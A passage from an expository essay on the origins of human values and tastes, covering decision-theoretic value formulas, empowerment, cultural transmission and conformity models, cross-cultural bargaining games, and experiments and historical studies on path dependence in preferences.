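The first term, r(o), is the intrinsic value of o. The sum adds up the differences that o makes to other outcomes x that the person cares about. For each of these,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)],

where P(x | o) is how likely the person thinks x is if o happens. The first bracket is what the person can expect with o, and the second is what they can expect without it.

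Suppose a woman values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and sees nothing good or bad in vaccination itself. She believes that her risk of flu is 5 per cent with the vaccine and 15 per cent without it. Then

V(vaccinated) = 0 + (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.15) = −0.5 + 1.5 = +1.

If she dislikes needles enough that r(vaccinated) is −0.3, the total falls to 0.7. If she is already immune and doesn't mind needles, the vaccine doesn't change her risk, so it is worth nothing to her.

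The probabilities have to reflect what the vaccine causes. People who get vaccinated may also wash their hands more often, and any flu they avoid that way should not count in the vaccine's favour. De Font-Reaulx adjusts the formula to allow for this. The sum must also leave out anything that V(x) already includes. If flu is bad partly because it makes the woman miss work, adding missed work as a separate outcome would count it twice.

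The formula can make a description of someone's values much shorter. An observer who knows what the woman believes about vaccines, seat belts and smoke alarms doesn't need to record her attitude to each of them, because her wish to stay alive and well explains all three. But this doesn't show that she has few intrinsic values. The formula takes r as given, and r could be nonzero for five outcomes or five thousand. If means turn into ends, she will also acquire new intrinsic values as she gets older.

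The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. Knowing that Macron's cousin wants to be healthy would not help anyone guess whether the cousin prefers opera or fishing. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that Spotify can predict which music he will like. Spotify uses data about other listeners and doesn't derive his liking for a band from a more basic want. Its success suggests that some tastes are easier to predict from such data than to deduce from more basic wants. He thinks, perhaps rightly, that such methods will fail in very personal or unprecedented situations.

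He also cites neuroscience research suggesting that the brain compares options using a common currency of subjective value. If that is right, it counts against Heylighen's claim that people's evaluations never combine into a single score. It still wouldn't mean that people want only one thing, because the brain could use the same currency to compare many different things they want.

### Control over the future

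In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that most human wants, including power, knowledge, status, self-actualisation and even curiosity and fun, come from seeking control over one's future. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction, love and altruism, because organisms that wanted only control would never mate.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a measure of this kind of control, called empowerment. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses, meaning the most information those actions could carry to its later senses. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. A prisoner who can choose only between two rooms has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, and a traveller who can reach any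 of eight towns has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Cannell argues that control helps with nearly any goal. Money and knowledge are useful for almost every plan, and status is useful too because much of what people can do depends on others. In simple simulated worlds, programs whose only goal is empowerment move to the middle of rooms, use keys and escape from predators, although nobody gave them these as separate goals.

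One critic gave several possible reasons why people seek things that increase their control. They may have learned from experience that status brings benefits, or worked it out by reasoning. The desire for status could also be one of the many inherited wants that Yudkowsky describes, even if status helps people get other things. The critic favoured this explanation, partly because some people care much more about status than others, and genes seem to influence how much they care. Cannell replied that people learn nearly all of their status-seeking. The genetic influence doesn't rule this out, since genes also affect wants that people learn.

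People also give up control to get other things. Someone who spends $100 on a meal has fewer options afterwards, and Cannell accepted that empowerment explains only the long-term part of what people want. But people give up options for decades when they have children or take religious vows. And if control is useful for nearly any goal, we learn very little about people's goals by seeing them pursue it.

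### Values people would keep on reflection

Wei Dai suggested that much of the complexity might be in people's behaviour rather than their values. He was considering the idea that people's actual values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, reached by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. They might discard most of their apparent values in the process.

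One person replied by asking whether Dai would give up boredom, sympathy for others or the desire not to be controlled too closely from outside. Dai thought he might. He got bored, but he saw no clear reason to turn that into a preference, and he sometimes wished he didn't get bored so easily. When he thought about the other two for long enough, he became unsure why he should keep them. According to another reply, the brain holds so much information that it would be as surprising for all of it to reduce to a short summary as for all the air in a room to gather in one corner.

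Dai objected that much of this information might have nothing to do with values. Some people with Tourette's syndrome swear involuntarily, but nobody would say they value swearing. Status quo bias might be another example. People who notice that they would refuse both to enter the experience machine and to leave it may decide that neither refusal reflects what they care about.

Another reply was that even simple-sounding values are hard to state precisely. Someone who wants to maximise pleasure still has to explain how to recognise pleasure in a brain and how to compare worlds with infinitely many happy beings. Dai answered that this would make all values complex, but would not show that human values are much more complex than a hedonist's.

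Reflection might also lead different people to different results. One of Dai's critics said he would start by strengthening his safeguards against oversimplifying his values, while Dai might start by weakening his own, so they could end up with very different values. Dai agreed that this could happen, and thought that people who begin with a strong feeling that values should be simple might end up with simple values without having made a mistake. If he is right, there may be no general answer to whether human values are simple on reflection.

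Another participant thought that reflection mostly changes people's priorities and rarely removes a want altogether. He approved of reading funny websites, but approved more of writing his novel, so he was unhappy with himself when the websites kept him from writing. Once he had done a good amount of work on the novel, he no longer minded reading the websites.

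## Societies teach different values

People who reflect on their values start from the ones they already have, many of which they learned from the people around them. A man who grew up in a Hindu village in Gujarat will probably decide differently about eating beef than one who grew up on a ranch in Texas. If societies teach different values, some of what people want will differ between groups, and those differences need not come from people's natures or from chance events in their own lives. We would still have to explain why groups settle on different rules and why people come to care about rules that others imposed on them.

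### Norms that sustain themselves

A norm is a rule that people in a group follow and expect one another to follow. Suppose two fishermen share a boat. They can split the catch equally, or they can use a finder's rule, which gives most of the fish to whoever spotted the shoal. Under the finder's rule, their shares even out over a season, but they waste time racing to spot fish. If they disagree about the rule, they quarrel and catch nothing. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the average payoff to the man choosing the row.

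| | Partner splits equally | Partner uses the finder's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Splits equally** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Uses the finder's rule** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both rules are equilibria, meaning neither man can do better by changing his rule alone. If both use the finder's rule, a man who switches alone to splitting equally gets 0 instead of 2, even though both would get 3 if they switched together.

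In a village where fishermen pair up at random, let p be the share who split equally. They earn 3p on average, while those who follow the finder's rule earn 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 2/5, so equal splitting earns more above 40 per cent and the finder's rule earns more below it. Two villages with the same fish and the same human nature could keep different rules for centuries because their founders had different habits.

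Punishment widens the range of norms a society can maintain. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, useful or not, if people also punish those who fail to punish. For example, a villager will wear an uncomfortable hat if he would lose his friends by going without it.

### Copying the majority

Boyd and Richerson had argued in 1985 that people also learn by conformity, which means that they are more likely to adopt a common behaviour than its share of the population would suggest. Suppose 60 per cent of adults follow a custom. If each child copies one adult at random, the share stays at 60 per cent. But if each child watches three adults and does what most of them do, the chance of adopting the custom is

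p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

or 64.8 per cent. In later generations the share rises to about 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent. If it had started at 40 per cent, the custom would have all but vanished within six generations. Conformity makes people within a group more alike, and it can also turn a small difference between two groups into a large one.

Copying the majority is often sensible, because finding out for oneself which behaviour works best takes time. But it can preserve a behaviour that works badly. The economist Samuel Bowles combines the two influences in a simple model. In Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, the number of copies that each person with trait x leaves in the next generation is

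rₓ = ασ(p − k) + (1 − α)(bₓ − bᵧ) + 1.

Here p is the share of people with trait x, and bₓ and bᵧ are the payoffs to x and its rival y. k is the value of p at which conformity favours neither trait, σ is the strength of conformity, and α is the weight of conformity relative to payoffs. Suppose α and k are 0.5, σ is 1, and the payoff to x is 0.3 lower than the payoff to y. When 90 per cent of people have x, rₓ is 0.2 − 0.15 + 1 = 1.05, so x spreads despite its lower payoff. The lower payoff outweighs x's popularity only when fewer than 80 per cent of people have x.

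Bowles's evidence that people learn preferences this way is mostly indirect. Ethnic groups keep distinct tastes in food, but children's tastes only weakly resemble their parents', so something besides parents must keep a group's tastes alike. That could be conformity, but it could also be what local shops sell. Bowles compares acquiring a preference to picking up an accent. The linguist William Labov found that people in Philadelphia got their accents from friends and rivals rather than from teachers or radio announcers.

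### How a rule becomes a want

Someone who follows a rule only when others are watching doesn't yet value it. Psychologists call it internalisation when people come to want what others once made them do. Internalisation is puzzling for the same reason as the banker's longing for the sea. Under the simple learning rule, a child who shares her toys for praise should stop once nobody praises her.

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) describes a simulation of one way taught values might persist after the teacher leaves. A program moved around a five-by-five grid and lost 0.045 points with each step forward. A simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square, then left after 6,000 rounds. An ordinary learning program soon stopped going to the square, because walking there now only lost it points. Another program had used the caregiver's rewards to train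 an internal model of what the caregiver would reward. After the caregiver left, this model supplied the rewards, and the program kept reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also worked in new situations. The program learned to cope with five obstacles, although the caregiver had rewarded it only on grids with one. In another task, the program had to move a boulder out of another player's way before that player could reach a goal, and the caregiver rewarded the program whenever the player got there. The program kept helping after the caregiver left. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the program learned to walk in loops that earned internal reward, and it reached the square less often. A child with too little guidance might similarly learn a distorted version of what her parents wanted.

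The programmers built in both the desire for approval and the switch to internal reward, so the simulation shows that this mechanism could work but not that children use it. The simulation also suggests another way for means to become ends. If the caregiver had rewarded the program for moving the boulder rather than for the other player's success, moving boulders would have become its goal.

Adults may also change their values to match what they do. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, expected a worker who becomes a foreman to adopt other foremen's opinions, because his old opinions conflict with giving orders. But obvious rewards can make it harder for people to adopt values as their own. In a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors, William Upton offered some of them money. Among people with a strong record of giving, those he offered money were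 substantially less likely to donate.

### Why minorities keep their values

Ethnic and religious minorities often last for many generations, even though conformity alone would leave each society with a single custom. Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, say that this persistence motivates much of the research on how values pass from parents to children. They attribute the persistence to parents' efforts to pass on their values.

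In the model of Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, a share q of the population has trait a and the rest have trait b. Each parent has one child. A parent with trait a passes it on directly with probability dᵃ, which rises with the parent's effort. If that fails, the child copies a random member of the population, who has trait a with probability q. The child therefore acquires trait a with probability dᵃ + (1 − dᵃ)q. The child of a parent with trait b acquires trait a with probability (1 − dᵇ)q. Weighting these by the two groups' sizes gives the next generation's share:

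q[dᵃ + (1 − dᵃ)q] + (1 − q)(1 − dᵇ)q = q + q(1 − q)(dᵃ − dᵇ).

When generations overlap and change is gradual, this becomes

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(dᵃ − dᵇ).

So trait a spreads whenever the parents who hold it are more successful at passing it on directly than parents with the other trait. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents love their children but judge the children's choices by their own tastes, which they call imperfect empathy. Parents therefore want children who share their trait, but those in the majority can put less effort into teaching it, because their children will probably pick it up from other people.

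Suppose passing on a trait with probability d takes a parent d²/2 in effort, and having a child with the same trait is worth V to the parent. Without effort, a parent with trait a has a chance q of having such a child, where q is the share of people with trait a. Effort adds d(1 − q) to that chance, and the best choice is d = (1 − q)V. If V is 0.5 for everyone and 20 per cent of people have trait a, parents in the minority choose d = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while those in the majority choose d = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The minority's share then grows by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048 in a generation, from 20 to nearly 25 per cent, and keeps growing until the groups are equal. If V were twice as large for parents with trait a as for the others, their share would settle at two-thirds.

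Both traits survive because parental effort substitutes for society's influence. If parents need society's help, one trait can take over. Suppose a child adopts a parent's trait directly only when a randomly chosen role model also has it. With the same costs and equal V, parents in both groups try equally hard, but when the split is 20 to 80, parents in the majority succeed four times as often, so the minority shrinks towards zero.

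The parents' efforts are also partly wasted, because the groups in the first example would change in the same way if minority parents cut their rate from 0.4 to 0.3 and majority parents did nothing. In *Beyond the Melting Pot*, Bisin and Verdier extend the argument to marriage and predict that members of small groups search harder for a spouse from their own group, partly to raise children in its traditions. Bisin and Verdier's (2026) survey in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* applies this kind of model to cultural polarisation and to attitudes that set minorities against the majority.

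The twin studies are a problem for the model because they suggest that a shared home, where the effect of parents' efforts should appear, explains little of why people in one society differ in their values. The model also assumes that children start without any preferences. This assumption seems more plausible for membership of a religion, which a child can hardly acquire without meeting people who practise it, than for how much someone likes adventure.

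### What work and markets teach

Adults also learn values from the way they earn a living. Bowles argues that markets and other economic institutions change people's preferences as well as their incentives. We can tell a change in preferences from a change in incentives by checking whether behaviour carries over from one setting to another. A worker who obeys his boss to avoid losing his job may have the same values as before, but if he also starts to demand more obedience from his children, his values have probably changed.

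The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found that men in the United States, Japan and Poland who made their own decisions at work put more value on independence in their leisure and in bringing up children. When Kohn followed people over time, he found that their work shaped their values as well as the reverse. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. In eight of the nine groups he examined, people whose work became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

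Bowles suspects that markets often do a poor job of teaching people to be generous and trustworthy. People who will never meet again gain little from a good reputation and have few chances to punish a cheat. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, people dividing $10 offered less when the researchers described the task as an exchange and used a quiz to decide who made the offer. Carpenter (2005) found in *Endogenous Social Preferences* that anonymity and market competition both made participants less concerned about others.

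These results may show only that a market brings out selfish behaviour people were already capable of. An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer comes closer to showing a change in preferences. Some groups played eight rounds of a game in which giving to a common fund was profitable, then seven rounds in which it was costly. Among groups that could talk beforehand, those who had started under the profitable rules gave less than those who had faced the costly choice all along. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think this was because they had missed out on practice in reasoning about fairness. But fifteen rounds in a laboratory are weak evidence about the effects of a working life, and Bowles concedes that few of the effects he describes have enough evidence to convince a confirmed sceptic.

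### Games in fifteen societies

*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports games that twelve field researchers ran in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. 564 pairs played it once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. If markets taught people to be selfish, people who have little to do with markets should be more generous.

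If everyone wanted only money, responders would accept any offer and proposers would offer as little as possible. Average offers among university students are usually 40 to 45 per cent, and students reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. The small-scale societies varied much more. The researchers also scored each society on how much its people depend on cooperation outside the close family for their livelihoods, and on how involved they are in markets.

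| Society | Cooperation score | Market score | Average offer | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 7 | 9 | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 6 | 5 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | 1 | 10 | 44% | 9 of 118 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 1 | 2.5 | 43% | 2 of 15 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 3 | 5 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Torguud, Mongolia | 2 | 9 | 35% | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 4 | 1.25 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
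| Machiguenga, Peru | 1 | 4.5 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 1 | 2 | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Henrich and colleagues found that people were more generous in societies with higher scores on either measure. Lamalera's whale hunters, who work in large crews, made the highest offers. Averaged across societies, offers were 43 per cent in the six most involved in markets and 36 per cent in the other nine. This result and Hoffman's could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Calling a game an exchange may make people bargain harder in that game, even if years of trading teach them to treat strangers fairly. The data can't isolate the effect of trade, because market involvement correlated at 0.91 with a society's political complexity and at 0.93 with how often its people dealt with strangers.

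The offers reflect beliefs as well as values, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will offer a lot. Average offers were higher than the most profitable offer in every society where the researchers could estimate it, but they acknowledge that uncertainty about what others would reject might explain this. The dictator game removes this problem by giving the other player no chance to refuse. The Hadza still gave away 20 per cent, the Orma of Kenya 31 per cent and the Tsimane' 32 per cent.

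Procedures differed between sites. One researcher explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to sharing meat, and the players in Lamalera divided cigarettes instead of money. These differences probably don't explain the whole pattern, because Joseph Henrich used the same procedure with three groups and got average offers of 26 per cent from the Machiguenga, 34 per cent from the Mapuche of Chile and 48 per cent from students in Los Angeles. But the same game may mean different things to different players. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In much of New Guinea a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation, so players who rejected large offers may have been avoiding a debt rather than punishing unfairness.

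Group membership accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was among people in the same society. Among the Hadza, for example, offers averaged 40 per cent in a large camp and 27 per cent in smaller ones. A person's sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict offers across the sample.

### Kinship and morality

In a 2019 study, the economist Benjamin Enke examined whether differences in family ties could explain moral differences between societies. He used ethnographers' records of more than 1,200 societies to measure how tightly each had bound people to their relatives, based on whether people lived in extended families, lived with parents after marrying, traced descent through only one parent's line, and belonged to local clans. He then matched these records to surveys of the societies' present-day descendants.

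Where kinship had been tight, people tended to give more weight to loyalty to their own group and less to principles that apply to everyone. They also trusted strangers less relative to people they knew, and relied more on shame than on guilt. Enke argues that this pattern and its opposite can both get people to cooperate. Relatives who live together can watch for cheats and shame them, but people who deal with strangers need rules that cover strangers and a conscience that restrains them when nobody is watching.

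The correlations don't show that kinship came first, since people who value loyalty to relatives may be more inclined to keep large families together. Populations with different kinship systems also differ in wealth, religion and government, and Enke could adjust only for the differences he had measured. Neighbouring societies often share ancestors and customs, so a thousand societies provide less evidence than a thousand independent cases would. The ethnographers also described these societies at different dates and with varying care.

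### Local conditions or one norm among several

Enke's explanation implies that moral rules suit the way people live, and some older studies support this idea. In 1959, Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies. They found that how people got and stored food predicted fairly well whether parents would stress compliance or assertion. In related studies, hunter-gatherers encouraged independence, while more stratified farming societies encouraged obedience. Robert Edgerton found that herders valued independence more than farmers did. The pattern held when he used the land's suitability for herding instead of what people did, so it did not arise only because independent people had taken up herding.

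But Edgerton also found that people's tribe predicted their values independently of their livelihood and surroundings. The Achuar and the Quichua both live in the forests of Ecuador and have nearly identical scores for cooperation and markets, yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Quichua 25 per cent. The same researcher ran both sets of games and paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers in both faced the same mix of responders. There were only 14 Achuar and 15 Quichua proposers, so chance may have exaggerated the gap.

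Trade in the medieval Mediterranean is another example. According to the economic historian Avner Greif, Maghribi merchants relied on their community to punish cheats, while the more individualistic Genoese developed formal ways of enforcing contracts. Each group's norms suited its own institutions, so a merchant would have gained little by being the only one to change. The Genoese system was more successful in the end, so the two systems, like the fishermen's rules, were not equally good.

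Local conditions can also make one norm more likely without making it inevitable. If bigger shoals raised the payoff from equal splitting from 3 to 8, villagers would do better by splitting equally once 20 per cent of the village did so, rather than 40. A village that started at 30 per cent would now switch to equal splitting, but one that started at 10 per cent would not. Across many villages, the norm would match fishing conditions fairly well, even though in some the outcome depended on the village's history. To measure the role of history, researchers need groups that live under similar conditions now but had different pasts.

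## Tests of whether past accidents shape present tastes and values

A custom can last for centuries without depending on past accidents. If a valley is too wet for wheat, its people may eat rice for 500 years, but they would be eating rice now whatever their ancestors had planted first. People's wants are path dependent if their early history could have gone differently and, under the same present conditions, this would have led to a lasting difference in what they want.

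Each society has only one history, so nobody can observe what its tastes and values would be if a past accident had gone differently. Experimenters get closest by randomly dividing similar people into separate groups, offering every group the same options, and seeing whether the groups' choices diverge.

### Eight charts for the same songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started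 with no downloads in each world.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no download counts. Quality here means how much a song appealed to listeners choosing on their own, which may not be what a music critic would mean by it.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people choosing alone. How well a song did also varied between worlds by more than random differences between listeners would explain. Both effects were stronger in a version that listed the songs by popularity than in one that scattered them over a grid. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere.

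The charts were still changing when the experiment ended, however. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and found that popularity had moved closer to quality in 15 of the 16 worlds (eight per layout). The average correlation between a song's popularity rank and its quality rank rose from about 0.63 to 0.78 with the grid, and from about 0.57 to 0.66 with the ordered list. Because samples of downloads are noisy, even people who saw no counts would have produced later-half correlations of only 0.79 with the grid and 0.75 with the list, so the grid worlds had almost caught up. In the one exception, an ordered-list world, a song that did only moderately well elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came top in the other seven ordered-list worlds.

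Van de Rijt's explanation is that 48 unknown songs are too many to try. The first listeners sampled a few and missed some of the best, while later listeners used the counts to find songs others had liked. On this account, social influence first made the good songs harder to find, then easier.

In a harsher test, Salganik and Watts had also turned the chart upside down partway through. The most popular song swapped its rank and download count with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap put the worse song ahead. Van de Rijt found that the better song was recovering in all 20 when the experiment ended.

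### Parties that swapped sides

A study of political opinions had a different result. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements about unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, participants saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. In the other two, participants did not see this, and the parties did not differ significantly on any issue.

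Where people could see the information, the gap between the parties more than doubled, and the parties swapped sides between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues. In one world, for example, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the parties took the opposite sides. Across all pairs of worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement changed 49 per cent of the time, about as often as if a coin toss had decided it. The answers of the first ten people in a world predicted the later split between the parties fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67.

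It is less clear how far people's existing views constrained the outcome. The split among people who answered without seeing the parties' positions should reflect those views. Macy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18 between this split and the split in the other worlds in their main results, but 0.43 when they compare the survey with a second experiment. In that experiment, 2,310 people competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would favour each statement. They also had to pick an explanation for their party's position before giving their own opinion. Existing views predicted the outcome of this experiment better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). Macy and colleagues suspect that the extra tasks shifted attention from what other people had said to the statement itself.

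The researchers also chose the issues because people had few settled views on them. They accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on matters like reproductive rights, so their results do not suggest that the parties could easily have swapped sides on abortion. Participants had to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", which may have encouraged them to express party loyalty rather than their own convictions.

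### When an early lead lasts

Whether an early accident has a lasting effect depends on how strongly people respond to it. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose option A on their own, but 95 per cent of the first hundred happen to choose it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own preference and the crowd's choices, 55 per cent of the next hundred will choose A. Its overall share then falls to 75 per cent, so only 45 per cent of the people after that choose it. The share keeps falling towards 15 per cent, and the effect of the accident fades. An early lead lasts only if the option attracts at least as large a share of newcomers as it already has. The Pólya urn is on the borderline, because the chance of drawing a colour always equals its current share.

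Van de Rijt tested this with seven choices, each between two similar things, such as two wallpapers or two works of modern art. In one version, 3,500 people saw a false early count of roughly 110 to 10 in favour of the less attractive option. The more attractive option still ended up ahead in all seven choices.

*The marginal majority effect* explains why Macy's groups behaved differently. Its authors, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, point out that some people simply go along with whichever option is ahead, even if the lead is tiny. Let x be the share of earlier people who chose A, the less appealing of two options. The chance that the next person chooses A is

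f(x) = g(x) + (M/2)u(x),

where g(x) changes smoothly with A's popularity, and u(x) is +1 if A is ahead and −1 if it is behind. M is therefore the sudden jump in A's chances when it takes the lead. The difference in appeal is d = 1 − 2g(½), or how much more often people would choose the better option if the two were equally popular. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that A can keep an early lead if M is greater than d.

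Suppose 45 per cent of people choose A when the options are level, so d is 0.10. If M is 0.20, a slight lead raises A's share of newcomers by half of M, to 55 per cent, and A can stay ahead. If M is only 0.06, the share rises to 48 per cent and A soon loses its lead. In the first case, A might settle at about 55 per cent, so an accident can have a lasting effect without producing a near-unanimous majority.

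They checked this against 57 questions from three experiments. Where M was greater than d, the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 27 of 28 questions. Where M was not greater, this happened for only 5 of 29. The options in each of Van de Rijt's pairs differed too much in appeal for social influence to put the worse one ahead. Macy's participants had weaker leanings, and they saw only which party was ahead, so a Democrat who broke with her party did not change what the next person saw unless she reversed the lead. Macy and colleagues chose this design partly to keep the effects of early accidents from wearing off. They also thought it realistic, because people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing by how much.

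These results support a limited version of Manheim's claim that accidents matter when options are about equally good. They also suggest that a strong enough bandwagon effect can outweigh a real difference in appeal.

The songs in the music experiment stayed on the list however few people chose them, so later listeners could rediscover them. In real markets, popularity also affects what people make next. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people both chose among images and edited them. When participants could see what was popular, early leads grew and the images became less diverse. People also made more cautious edits, and more often expanded features an image already had. According to the paper, this may be partly because they were starting from different images. If artists and manufacturers respond the same way,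 an early accident could last because nobody develops the alternatives.

None of these experiments shows that people acquired a new taste. Someone who downloads a song because it is popular may forget it by the next day, and each person could take part in the music experiment only once. Researchers have to follow people into a new setting to find out whether past experience changes what they want.

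### What migrants buy and eat

In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined American shoppers' life histories with records of the packaged goods they bought. A shopper who moves to another state finds the same products and prices as her new neighbours. If she keeps buying the brands that sell well in her old state, the difference between her purchases and theirs probably comes from her past.

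When people moved, about 60 per cent of the gap between their brand purchases and those of their new neighbours closed straight away. The rest took more than 20 years to shrink by half. Suppose a brand of coffee has 60 per cent of sales in one state and 40 per cent in another. A typical migrant from the first state to the second would buy it 48 per cent of the time soon after moving, and still about 44 per cent two decades later. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute 40 per cent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares to preferences formed by past experience.

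The differences between states may go back to the order in which brands arrived. In 2009, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanjay Dhar reported that brands tend to sell best in the cities they entered first, even when they entered more than a century ago. This fits path dependence closely, since a company that had started somewhere else would probably have different strongholds today. But companies did not choose their first cities at random, and they may have kept advertising more heavily there. Shoppers can also keep buying a brand out of habit, like the lever pressing of Adams's rats, rather than because they like it more.

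Some food preferences reduce people's nutrition, which makes them harder to dismiss as trivial habits. The economist David Atkin found that migrants between Indian states kept many of their home state's food preferences and got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours. A family from a rice-growing state, for example, may keep buying rice where wheat is cheaper. Atkin estimated that the worst-affected migrants would consume 7 per cent more calories if they had their neighbours' tastes.

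Atkin argued that regional tastes formed because families ate the foods that grew well nearby, which were cheap, and their children came to prefer them. If so, the original differences came from soil and climate rather than chance. These tastes still count as path dependent, because once people move, two families facing the same prices can want different foods depending on what they ate before.

People who migrate may differ from those who stay behind, and migrants often live near others from their home state, who help preserve the old tastes. These studies are still good evidence that early experience affects ordinary tastes for decades. Parents, schools and laws can preserve a society's values for much longer than one lifetime, which makes it harder to hold present conditions constant in studies of those values.

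### The slave trade and the plough

Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) compared records of the Atlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades with surveys from 17 African countries. People whose ethnic groups had lost more members to slavery trusted their neighbours, relatives and local governments less. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that distrust was useful when people risked being kidnapped or sold by acquaintances, and that parents passed it on even after the danger ended.

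People may also still be suspicious because the raids damaged local government and their institutions are still bad. To separate this effect from inherited distrust, Nunn and Wantchekon compared the history of each person's ethnic group with the history of the place where the person now lives. Both predicted distrust, but the group's history had the larger effect, which suggests that people inherited some of their distrust. Groups that already had little trust may also have been more willing to sell their neighbours. Nunn and Wantchekon tried to rule this out by using a group's historical distance from the coast to predict how many people it had lost. They found no similar link between distance from the coast and trust outside Africa, where the slave trade could not have produced one.

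Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's hypothesis that the plough had shaped ideas about men's and women's work. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, and it reduces the need for weeding, which women and children often did. Men therefore did more of the farming in plough societies, and people may have come to regard the home as a woman's proper place.

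Alesina and colleagues used the same ethnographers' records as Enke and found that the descendants of plough users have less equal attitudes towards women, and that fewer of the women among them work outside the home. But land that suits ploughing might also favour some other way of life that explains the difference. They therefore looked at children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country but whose ancestors had farmed differently, and found a similar pattern.

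Plough use was not random either, because ploughs suit crops such as wheat and barley better than sorghum or millet. The evidence suggests that people's values would be different today if their ancestors had farmed differently, but it doesn't suggest that a small accident could have changed them.

### Six centuries of antisemitism

During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns accused Jews of poisoning wells and massacred them. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) found that towns with these massacres had more attacks on Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi party. After 1933, these towns deported more of their Jewish residents, and people there wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Many German towns had expelled their Jewish residents in the centuries between, so continuous conflict between neighbours is unlikely to explain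 the pattern.

Persistence over nearly 600 years does not by itself show path dependence. Voigtländer and Voth treat the massacres as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was. If the hatred came first, those towns might have been more antisemitic in the 1920s even without the massacres. To show that the massacres themselves changed later attitudes, a researcher would need to compare similar towns where something close to chance, such as whether a rumour arrived a week before or after the plague, decided whether a massacre took place.

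Voigtländer and Voth also found less continuity in cities with a lot of trade, where intolerance would have been more costly, and in cities with a lot of immigration, where newcomers would have diluted local attitudes.

Giuliano and Nunn (2021) offer a more general account of when tradition weakens. Following tradition makes sense if earlier generations lived in similar conditions, but not if the climate keeps changing and old methods stop working. They measured how much the climate varied from one generation to the next between 500 and 1900 in the places where people's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors lived in less stable climates said that tradition mattered less to them, and their practices had changed more over time. Among the children of immigrants to the United States, those with such ancestry were also less likely to marry within their ancestral group or speak its language at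 home.

If that is right, a rule left by a past accident is more likely to last where conditions are stable enough that copying one's grandparents is useful. A changing environment can gradually erase the effects of an earlier event.

### Are neighbouring places separate evidence?

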